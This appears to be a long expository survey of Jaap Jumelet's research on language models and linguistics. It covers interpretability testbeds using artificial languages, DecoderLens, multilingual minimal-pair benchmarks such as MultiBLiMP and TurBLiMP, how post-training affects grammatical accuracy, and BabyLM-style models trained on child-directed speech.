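In *Transparency at the Source*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) next made the artificial language more like a real one. They derived a probabilistic grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. A simple grammar of this kind records that "dog" is a noun and "bark" is a verb, but not that dogs are more likely to bark than cats are. They therefore used a program that repeatedly splits grammatical categories into more specific ones and keeps a split if it makes the original sentences sufficiently more probable. This turned 96 categories into 718. The final grammar had 2.5 million rules and 54,497 different words, and they used it to generate 7.5 million training sentences.

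Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the true probability of each word, and with it the best perplexity that a model could achieve. For *n* words with probabilities *P*(*w*ᵢ), perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *P*(*w*ᵢ))

A perplexity of 64 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 64 equally probable words.

The calculation differs between two types of model. Causal models, such as GPT-2, predict each word from the words before it. The true probability of the fifth word is then the probability that a sentence begins with these five words, divided by the probability that it begins with the first four. Researchers had known how to calculate this since the 1990s. Masked models, such as BERT, predict a hidden word from the words on both sides, and for these Jumelet and Zuidema worked out a new formula:

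*P*(word | context) = Σⱼ *P*(category *j* | context) × *P*(word | category *j*)

If the hidden word could be a noun or an adjective, the formula combines how probable each category is in that position with how often that category produces a given word. Other researchers found a similar formula at about the same time.

Jumelet and Zuidema then trained small versions of five well-known Transformers. The best masked model, DeBERTa, reached a perplexity of 71.1, against an optimum of 63.9. The best causal model, GPT-2, reached 192.8, against an optimum of 183.1. DeBERTa's lower perplexity doesn't mean it was the better model, because a masked model uses the words on both sides of a gap, which leaves far fewer possible words to fill it. A masked model's probabilities also don't multiply to the probability of the whole sentence, so its score is a "pseudo-perplexity".

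Dividing each score by its own optimum gives a fairer comparison. DeBERTa was then about 11% above the best possible value and GPT-2 about 5%, so the causal model came closer. Causal models learned more slowly but kept improving with more data, while masked models levelled off at around 500,000 sentences. The size of the causal gap is somewhat uncertain, because the algorithm was so slow that Jumelet and Zuidema could calculate the causal optimum for only 1,100 words.

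They also trained a probe to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from DeBERTa's internal states. It was right about 90% of the time on words that were not in the probe's training data, so it could not have memorised their usual categories. The probe did worse where DeBERTa's probabilities were further from the true ones, with a correlation of −0.51. Jumelet and Zuidema concluded that a model must represent parts of speech to predict words well. The correlation is too weak to establish this, because the probe also did better on words that were more probable under the grammar. Less predictable words may be harder for both the model and the probe.

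As in real English, a few words in the generated text were very common and most were rare. But the sentences tended to be shorter, and their words fitted together less well. Jumelet and Zuidema also trained models on the original sentences from books. DeBERTa reached a perplexity of 41.1 on these and GPT-2 reached 115.0, far below even the optimum for the generated text. Real sentences evidently contain cues that the grammar had lost, such as which nouns go with which verbs. Jumelet and Zuidema left open exactly which cues had disappeared and how far findings on the generated text apply to natural language.

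This setup brings artificial language closer to natural language, but the grammar alone cannot fully determine whether an explanation of a model is correct. The grammar shows how the text was generated, and a model that has not reached the optimum may still use shortcuts that are not in it. Jumelet and Zuidema did not test interaction methods on this corpus. *Finding Structure in Language Models* calls such a test a natural next step.

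### DecoderLens

Jumelet also worked on methods that use a model's architecture. Some Transformers, especially those for translation and speech, have an encoder, which processes the input in a series of layers, and a decoder, which writes the output based on the encoder's last layer. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023), with Jumelet as last author, connects the decoder to an earlier layer instead. The decoder then produces readable text from an intermediate stage of processing, without a trained probe.

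Their clearest results came from a small model they had trained to find values that make a logical formula true. One formula required exactly one of "not *a*" and "not *d*" to be true. Using the third of six layers, the decoder made both *a* and *d* false, which satisfies each part but breaks the condition that connects them. Using the fourth layer or a later one, it answered correctly. This pattern was common, which suggests that the model first processed parts of a formula locally and combined them later.

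In the speech recognition model Whisper, the first seven of 24 layers produced nothing for one recording. Layer 15 produced "turning off gadgets that are not news can save a lot of energy", and by layer 21 "not news" had become "not in use". Langedijk and colleagues also asked Flan-T5, a question-answering model, for the capitals of 193 countries. Some middle layers gave more correct answers than the last layer when the questions had normal capital letters, but the last layer was best when the questions were in lower case.

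The method has its own faithfulness problem. The decoder learned to work with the last layer, so an empty or strange answer from an early layer may only mean that the information is in a form the decoder can't use. Well-formed answers can also mislead, since the decoder in the logic experiment produced correctly formatted answers even from random noise. Langedijk and colleagues pointed out that DecoderLens doesn't show how a layer solves a problem or which of its components are responsible, and recommended combining it with other methods.

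### What models learn together

With Lucas Weber, Elia Bruni and Hupkes, Jumelet studied how models learn rather than single predictions. A language model has to learn agreement, word order and much else at the same time. *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* (Weber et al., 2021) treated these as separate tasks that might help each other. The tasks in the study were nine contexts that allow negative polarity items. LSTMs needed fewer examples to learn the rarer contexts, and the correlation between a context's frequency and the number of examples needed was 0.89.

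This could mean that the LSTMs reused what they had learned from common contexts, or it could reflect the additional text of every other kind they had processed by the time they had seen enough examples of a rare context. Weber and colleagues therefore trained new models on text in which polarity items appeared in only one of the nine contexts. For seven of the nine, these models learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than models trained on all contexts, and the differences were generally larger for rarer contexts. This makes it more likely that the benefit came from the other polarity contexts and not just from more English text in general.

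In a second study, Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, extended the idea to all the constructions in BLiMP. They trained a model a little further on one construction and measured how its accuracy changed on all the others. The difficulty is that every sentence contains many constructions at once, so training on one also trains the rest. Their solution was to use minimal pairs:

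*g*Δ = *g*⁺ − *g*⁻

Here *g*⁺ is the gradient for the grammatical sentences, which gives the direction in which training would change the model's parameters, and *g*⁻ is the gradient for the ungrammatical ones. Whatever the sentences share should largely cancel out. This assumes that the effects of different constructions simply add up, which may not be quite true, but the extra training barely affected the model's perplexity on ordinary text and changed only about 5% of the parameters on average.

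Larger models transferred more between related constructions. In the largest of the three (about 203 million parameters), transfer correlated more strongly with whether two constructions belonged to the same grammatical phenomenon (0.33) than with how much vocabulary they shared (0.16). Grammar therefore mattered beyond shared words, although neither correlation is strong.

*The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) tracked how gender bias developed in an LSTM during its training on English Wikipedia text. The model's representation of gender went through several phases, and the information became increasingly concentrated in the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words. Changing these embeddings could reduce bias in a later task that used the model's representations to compare the meaning of sentences. But the model represented female and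 male gender differently, and van der Wal and colleagues warned that simple corrections might introduce new biases.

### Jumelet's views on interpretability and the direction of AI

Jumelet also became an organiser of BlackboxNLP, the workshop on analysing neural networks for language where he had published his first paper. His ACL Anthology author page lists him as a co-editor of its proceedings for 2023 and 2024. In 2024, he, Hosein Mohebbi, Michael Hanna, Afra Alishahi and Zuidema presented a tutorial on interpretability methods designed specifically for Transformers. They planned to begin with the misleading results that general-purpose methods can give for these models.

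In his thesis, Jumelet draws a similar lesson from his own work. He concludes by calling for careful evaluation of interpretability methods and admits that the decision to focus on feature interactions "may have been suboptimal". When he and Zuidema began that study in 2021, attribution methods dominated interpretability research. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, was still new. Jumelet thought faithfulness might be less of a problem for methods tied closely to a model's components, though he still saw value in the more general explanations that attribution provides.

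Research since then supports the call for careful evaluation more clearly than the hope that mechanistic methods would reduce the problem. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still lists distinguishing faithful explanations from stories that people impose on a model as one of the main challenges of mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that an analysis may identify a real mechanism but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Such an explanation would be faithful to the mechanism it describes but incomplete as an account of the behaviour.

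Researchers have made progress on evaluation. *MIB* (2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing mechanistic methods. Its results support attribution methods but cast doubt on how well sparse autoencoders recover known variables. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for splitting a network's internal states into separate features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about a model's inner workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour. Jumelet and Zuidema's experiments with artificial languages had already met part of this standard, because a method could clearly fail them.

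Jumelet was concerned about commercial interests in AI, but he wrote in the preface to *Finding Structure in Language Models* that he was optimistic AI research would help answer fundamental questions in linguistics and other sciences.

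## Postdoctoral research in Groningen on many languages and on child language, since 2025

The last section of *Finding Structure in Language Models* discusses what linguistics and language technology can offer each other. A diagram in the opening chapter shows that linguistic concepts help to explain how models behave, and that the behaviour of models may help to explain linguistic concepts, though Jumelet marked the second idea with a question mark. In the closing section, he argues that small models can be used to test theories of how people acquire language, and that the field's focus on English puts other languages at a disadvantage.

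His next post, in Groningen, let him work on both points. He joined InCLow, the research group that associate professor Arianna Bisazza founded. According to InCLow's *Arianna Bisazza*, she holds a Vidi grant from the Dutch Research Council (NWO) to improve models for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, by drawing on what is known about how children learn to speak. The same grant supports Jumelet.

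### Minimal pairs for 101 languages

Researchers had built large sets of minimal pairs for English and a few other languages, usually by writing templates or editing sentences by hand, which requires a specialist in each language. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and Bisazza (2025) automated the work with two databases that linguists had already compiled. Universal Dependencies contains sentences annotated for grammatical structure in 167 languages, and UniMorph lists the inflected forms of words in 183 languages.

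Their program first collects sentences in which a noun is the subject of a verb. It then has to find out whether the language really requires the two to agree. In Turkish, a plural subject usually takes a singular verb, so a model that preferred the singular would be right and still lose marks. The program therefore estimates

*P*(verb has feature *x* | subject has feature *x*)

from the database. For plural subjects that come before the verb, the result is 98.9% in Dutch and 16.1% in Turkish. The program discards a type of agreement if a statistical test shows the probability to be below 90%, but keeps it if the test is inconclusive. For 14 of the 101 languages, no type of agreement passed the test outright, so some of their supposedly ungrammatical sentences may be acceptable.

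Next, the program replaces the verb with another form of the same verb, which turns "The boys walk" into "The boys walks". Finally, it limits each condition to 100 pairs per language and gives rare combinations of features a better chance of selection, so that the most common verbs don't dominate. This reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321. These pairs cover agreement in number, person and gender between subjects and either verbs or participles. The abstract of the 2025 version gives the total as more than 125,000. Joakim Nivre joined as an author for the journal version (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026), whose abstract gives the total as more than 128,000.

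Jumelet and his co-authors tested 17 models in the 2025 version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored highest, both averaging 90.2%. Accuracy was higher for larger models and for languages that are more common on the web.

The exception was Goldfish, a series of small models that each learned a single language from at most one gigabyte of text. Goldfish models exist for 70 of the 101 languages, and on those they averaged 93.8%, compared with 93.2% for Gemma and 92.6% for Llama. The Goldfish model was significantly better than every other model in 14 languages, many of them low-resource. Llama was significantly better than every other model in seven languages, and Gemma in three. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* gives the size of the Goldfish models as 500 million parameters, while *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) gives it as 125 million. Even the higher figure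 is less than a hundredth of Llama's size.

The average lead is small, and the significance threshold of 0.1 was lenient for so many comparisons. Still, it is remarkable that models of this size could compete. Jumelet and colleagues concluded that regional projects may serve neglected languages better than adding those languages to a giant model's training data. Agreement is only a small part of what speakers need from a language model, so the result only partly supports this conclusion. The researchers also did not establish why the large models fell behind. The cause could be the amount and quality of the text in each language, or having to handle all the languages at once.

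One likely contributor is the way models split words into pieces. When the correct verb form had more pieces than the incorrect one, the two best large models were more likely to choose wrongly. Nouns between the subject and verb with the wrong number, person or gender also made errors more likely, as Linzen and colleagues had found in 2016, but distance itself did not.

The benchmark may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones. *Copy First, Translate Later* calls it "fairly simple", because Goldfish models already average 95.8% on European languages. Polarity items, the subject of Jumelet's first paper, can be harder. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests them in many languages and compares six models' scores with their scores on MultiBLiMP. In Icelandic the average was 66.7%, against 86.4% for agreement, and in Armenian it was 73.4% against 91.8%. But the models differed widely. On the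 Icelandic polarity items, EuroLLM, a model for mainly European languages, scored 6.4% and Gemma 93.6%. Icelandic and Armenian each had fewer than 50 polarity pairs. A high score for agreement evidently doesn't guarantee a high score on other constructions, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

A benchmark for a single language can test its grammar in more detail. In *TurBLiMP*, Başar, Padovani and colleagues, including Jumelet (2025), covered 16 grammatical phenomena in Turkish with 1,000 pairs each, starting from sentences they wrote by hand. Turkish allows all six orders of subject, object and verb, and it forms many subordinate clauses with suffixes on the verb, so they also varied word order and the form of subordinate clauses. Thirty native speakers rated a sample of the sentences and clearly distinguished the acceptable from the unacceptable ones. The 13 models often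 did well, but several did badly on sentences like "Pelin chose the jacket and Cem the trousers", where Turkish leaves out the first verb and requires the same word order in both halves. The larger Gemma 3 model got 70.4% of these right, while a Goldfish model trained on a gigabyte of Turkish got only 14.9%. Basar and Bisazza (2026) found that an uneven distribution of morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, may significantly influence results in a Turkish benchmark of this kind.

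### Grammar after post-training

The models that people talk to have gone through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and suit human preferences. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, this step had lowered accuracy, for example from 90.2% to 85.8% for the largest Gemma 3 model. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, investigated the loss in October 2026. Zhanyu Chen was a student at Groningen. They used a version of MultiBLiMP with 121,305 pairs, compared models from six families before and after post-training, and tested each in four ways:

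- Direct: compare the probabilities of the two sentences, with no instruction.
- English prompt: do the same after a line such as "The following is a sentence in German."
- Native prompt: do the same after that line in the language itself, "Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch."
- Question: ask the model which of the two sentences is grammatically correct, and have it answer 1 or 2.

For the largest model in each family, average accuracy on the direct test fell from 81.85% to 78.32%. Chen and Jumelet concluded that low-resource languages are the worst affected, but the raw figures seem to show the opposite. The table groups the languages by how much text they have in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

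| Text available | Languages | Before (%) | After (%) | Fall (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 7 | 97.85 | 94.51 | 3.34 | 7.0 |
| High | 38 | 93.86 | 89.94 | 3.92 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 20 | 83.21 | 79.00 | 4.21 | 12.7 |
| Low or none | 36 | 65.31 | 62.53 | 2.78 | 18.2 |

The fall in points is smallest in the bottom group. But a model that guesses gets 50%, so at 65.31% there is not much left to lose. Chen and Jumelet therefore divide the fall by the accuracy above chance:

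(before − after) / (before − 50)

The last column applies this formula to the averages, and the order reverses. Chen and Jumelet calculated the measure language by language for Gemma 3 and found the same order in its largest version, from 7.1% in the top group to 20.6% in the bottom one. In the smallest version, the medium group lost slightly more than the bottom group. The measure becomes unstable when accuracy before post-training is close to 50%, and they had to leave out 12 languages in which a Gemma 3 model did no better than chance.

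Chen and Jumelet found better support by following individual pairs. They took the pairs that each model had solved before post-training and checked which ones it got wrong afterwards. Models mostly lost pairs whose two probabilities had been close. Low-resource languages have more of these pairs, but that did not fully explain the losses. In all six families, the odds of losing a pair at the same difference in probability were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the bottom group than in the top group. Some of these losses may be pairs that the model had first solved by luck, which are more common where accuracy is near chance.

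It is less certain that the models lost knowledge of grammar. Chen and Jumelet scored the original models on plain sentences but the post-trained ones on sentences inside the chat format, so the format may account for part of the fall. Gemma 4's results give some reason to suspect this. Its score fell the most on the direct test, from 85.56% to 76.09%, but only from 84.38% to 82.33% when it was asked which sentence was correct. The relative loss ranged from 1.4% for TinyAya, the smallest of the six models, to 30.9% for Gemma 4. The models' developers have not published their post-training methods, so Chen and Jumelet could not determine the cause.

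Gemma 4 also differed from the other models in doing better on questions than on the direct test after post-training. The others did worse on questions, by as much as 22 percentage points for Llama 3. Chen and Jumelet call this the inarticulate gap, because these models assign the right probabilities more often than they give the right answer. Song and colleagues had already found such a gap in English. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the gap was 22.8 points for the languages with the most text and 3.5 for those with the least, because a model that scores near chance on the direct test can't do much worse on questions. In the largest version, the gap was 3.8 points in the top group and 4.7 in the bottom one, so the difference between languages with more and less text comes from the smaller models.

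A native-language prompt raised the average for post-trained models from 78.32% to 80.61%, with a larger gain for low-resource languages. Chen and Jumelet take this as a reason not to rely on English prompts. But the average with an English prompt was 80.13%, so most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model which language to expect.

### What sentence probabilities can show

Most of Jumelet's work on grammar assumes that a model knows a rule if it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Critics have questioned this for years, since a rare sentence can still be grammatical. Evelina Leivada and colleagues objected that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with another. They argued that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

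Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explained why no such threshold should be expected. They treat a sentence as the result of a message and the way a speaker puts it into words, which may include an error. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability that someone wants to express message *m*, *ε* the small chance of an error and *K* the number of errors that could occur. For a correct sentence and a version with one error, their assumptions give roughly

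*P*(correct) ≈ *P*(*m*)(1 − *ε*)

*P*(incorrect) ≈ *P*(*m*)(1 − *ε*)*ε*/*K*

Dividing the first by the second cancels the message and leaves *K*/*ε*, so only the error matters. This doesn't work when the messages differ. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people seldom talk about several moons.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and larger differences between them went with larger differences in human judgments. Across unrelated sentences, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly, as expected. These results are a good defence of minimal pairs, and MultiBLiMP comes close to the ideal because the sentences in each pair differ in a single inflection. But the critics are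 right that probability alone doesn't show whether a single sentence is grammatical.

Asking the model directly has a different weakness, because a model could know the grammar of a language without ever having seen the word "grammatical", as Hu and colleagues point out. The low scores of most models on Chen and Jumelet's questions fit this explanation, but Gemma 4's results suggest that questions don't always underestimate what a model knows.

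### Does child-directed speech help?

Adults speak to young children in short, repetitive sentences, and many researchers have thought this makes language easier to learn. In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues reported that a model trained on 5 million words of such speech handled grammar as well as a much larger model trained on 30 billion words of other text. If that held generally, child-directed speech would be valuable training material for languages with little text.

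In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) tested whether child-directed language helps models learn syntax in English, French and German. They trained some small Transformers on what adults said to children in CHILDES, a database of transcribed conversations, and others on the same number of words from Wikipedia. Each collection had between 2.3 and 4.3 million words. English sentences averaged 6 words in the CHILDES text and 25 in the Wikipedia text.

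Results on existing tests were mixed. Models that predict the next word scored 61% on BLiMP whether they were trained on child-directed speech or Wikipedia. On Zorro, which Huebner and colleagues designed around words familiar to children, models trained on child-directed speech scored 76% and those trained on Wikipedia scored 69%. Part of this advantage came from constructions with questions, since questions make up 40% of the English child-directed sentences. On CLAMS, a test of subject-verb agreement, models trained on Wikipedia did better in all three languages.

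These comparisons may favour whichever model has seen the test words more often. Padovani and colleagues therefore built a new agreement test, FIT-CLAMS, using only nouns and verbs that occur in both collections. They divided the words into ten frequency bands and chose words from every band, once according to their frequency in CHILDES and once according to Wikipedia. They also kept the verb the same in both sentences and changed the subject, as in "The boy walks" and "The boys walks". The score then depends on

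log *P*(walks | the boy) − log *P*(walks | the boys)

and a verb that is common in the training text can't win simply because it is common. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Training text | Test words chosen by frequency in | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | CHILDES | 63 | 78 | 73 |
| Child-directed speech | Wikipedia | 63 | 67 | 69 |
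| Wikipedia | CHILDES | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75 | 88 | 82 |

Models trained on Wikipedia did better in every comparison, even with words chosen to suit the model trained on child-directed speech. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that child-directed speech is generally better for learning agreement from text. Padovani and colleagues suggested that its repetitiveness lets a model rely on memorised combinations, whereas more varied text forces it to generalise. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker. Word frequency explained less of the behaviour of the more accurate models, but the correlation was only −0.34 and not statistically significant.

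The result is weak evidence about how children learn, because children hear speech in situations they can see and respond to. The models received only transcripts, with no conversation or feedback. Some of the child-directed sentences also contain verbs that don't agree with their subjects, which may have made agreement harder to learn. Padovani and colleagues recommended testing child-directed speech in models that learn through interaction.

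### BabyBabelLM and the BabyLM workshops

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train models on no more text than a person encounters while growing up, at most 100 million words. Jumelet took part in the first year with an entry from the ILLC. He later became one of the organisers and co-wrote the calls for papers for the 2025 and 2026 workshops. The challenge initially used only English, and a theory of language learning tested only on English may not hold for other languages.

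Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) collected text in 45 languages for *BabyBabelLM* to make other comparisons possible. The text includes child-directed speech, children's books, school materials and subtitles. They excluded stories written by language models because these are less varied than human language. Since the same content takes more characters in some languages than in others, they measured each collection by the number of English words that would carry the same content. Nine languages have about 100 million, 15 have 10 million and 21 have 1 million.

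They then trained a 17-million-parameter model for each language. Most of the models trained on 100 million words scored above 80% on MultiBLiMP, including 90.5% for Dutch and 94.1% for French. The models mostly scored close to chance on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Single-language models generally did better on agreement than one larger model trained on all 45 languages, similar to the Goldfish result. But the multilingual model went through its training text once and the others ten times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing languages. Adding English text to the other large collections hardly changed agreement scores.

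Collections of similar size can contain different kinds of text. Those for sixteen languages come entirely from general multilingual sources, and many others include subtitles or Wikipedia articles to make up for missing child-directed speech. Jumelet and colleagues therefore advise against interpreting differences between models directly as differences between languages. The 2026 BabyLM workshop uses the English, Dutch and Chinese collections for a new multilingual track, although the Dutch one contains very little transcribed speech.

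In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) criticise this whole line of research. They found no agreement on what counts as realistic input for a child, and they object that a model trained on the same 100 million words ten times gets far more exposure than a child who hears them once. The best model in their review scored 86% on BLiMP, where individual people score around 90%. Models did much worse on rarer constructions that matter more to theories of acquisition.

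These constructions are central to the poverty of the stimulus argument, according to which children hear too little to learn grammar from experience alone and so must have inborn constraints. Bazin and colleagues conclude that small language models have neither refuted nor confirmed the argument. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, which Bisazza co-wrote, is somewhat more favourable to learning from experience. The models it tested did better than chance on such constructions after only 10 million words, but improved less than children do as the amount of input grew.

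Bazin and colleagues also argue that models must learn differently from children, because training them on speech rather than written text makes no consistent difference. For the Padovani study, they compare only the BLiMP scores, which were equal, but on FIT-CLAMS written text was better. The FIT-CLAMS result still counts against treating these models as stand-ins for children, but only if children depend on child-directed speech. Linguists disagree about whether they do, and Bazin and colleagues themselves cite the Tsimane of Bolivia, whose children hear very little of it.
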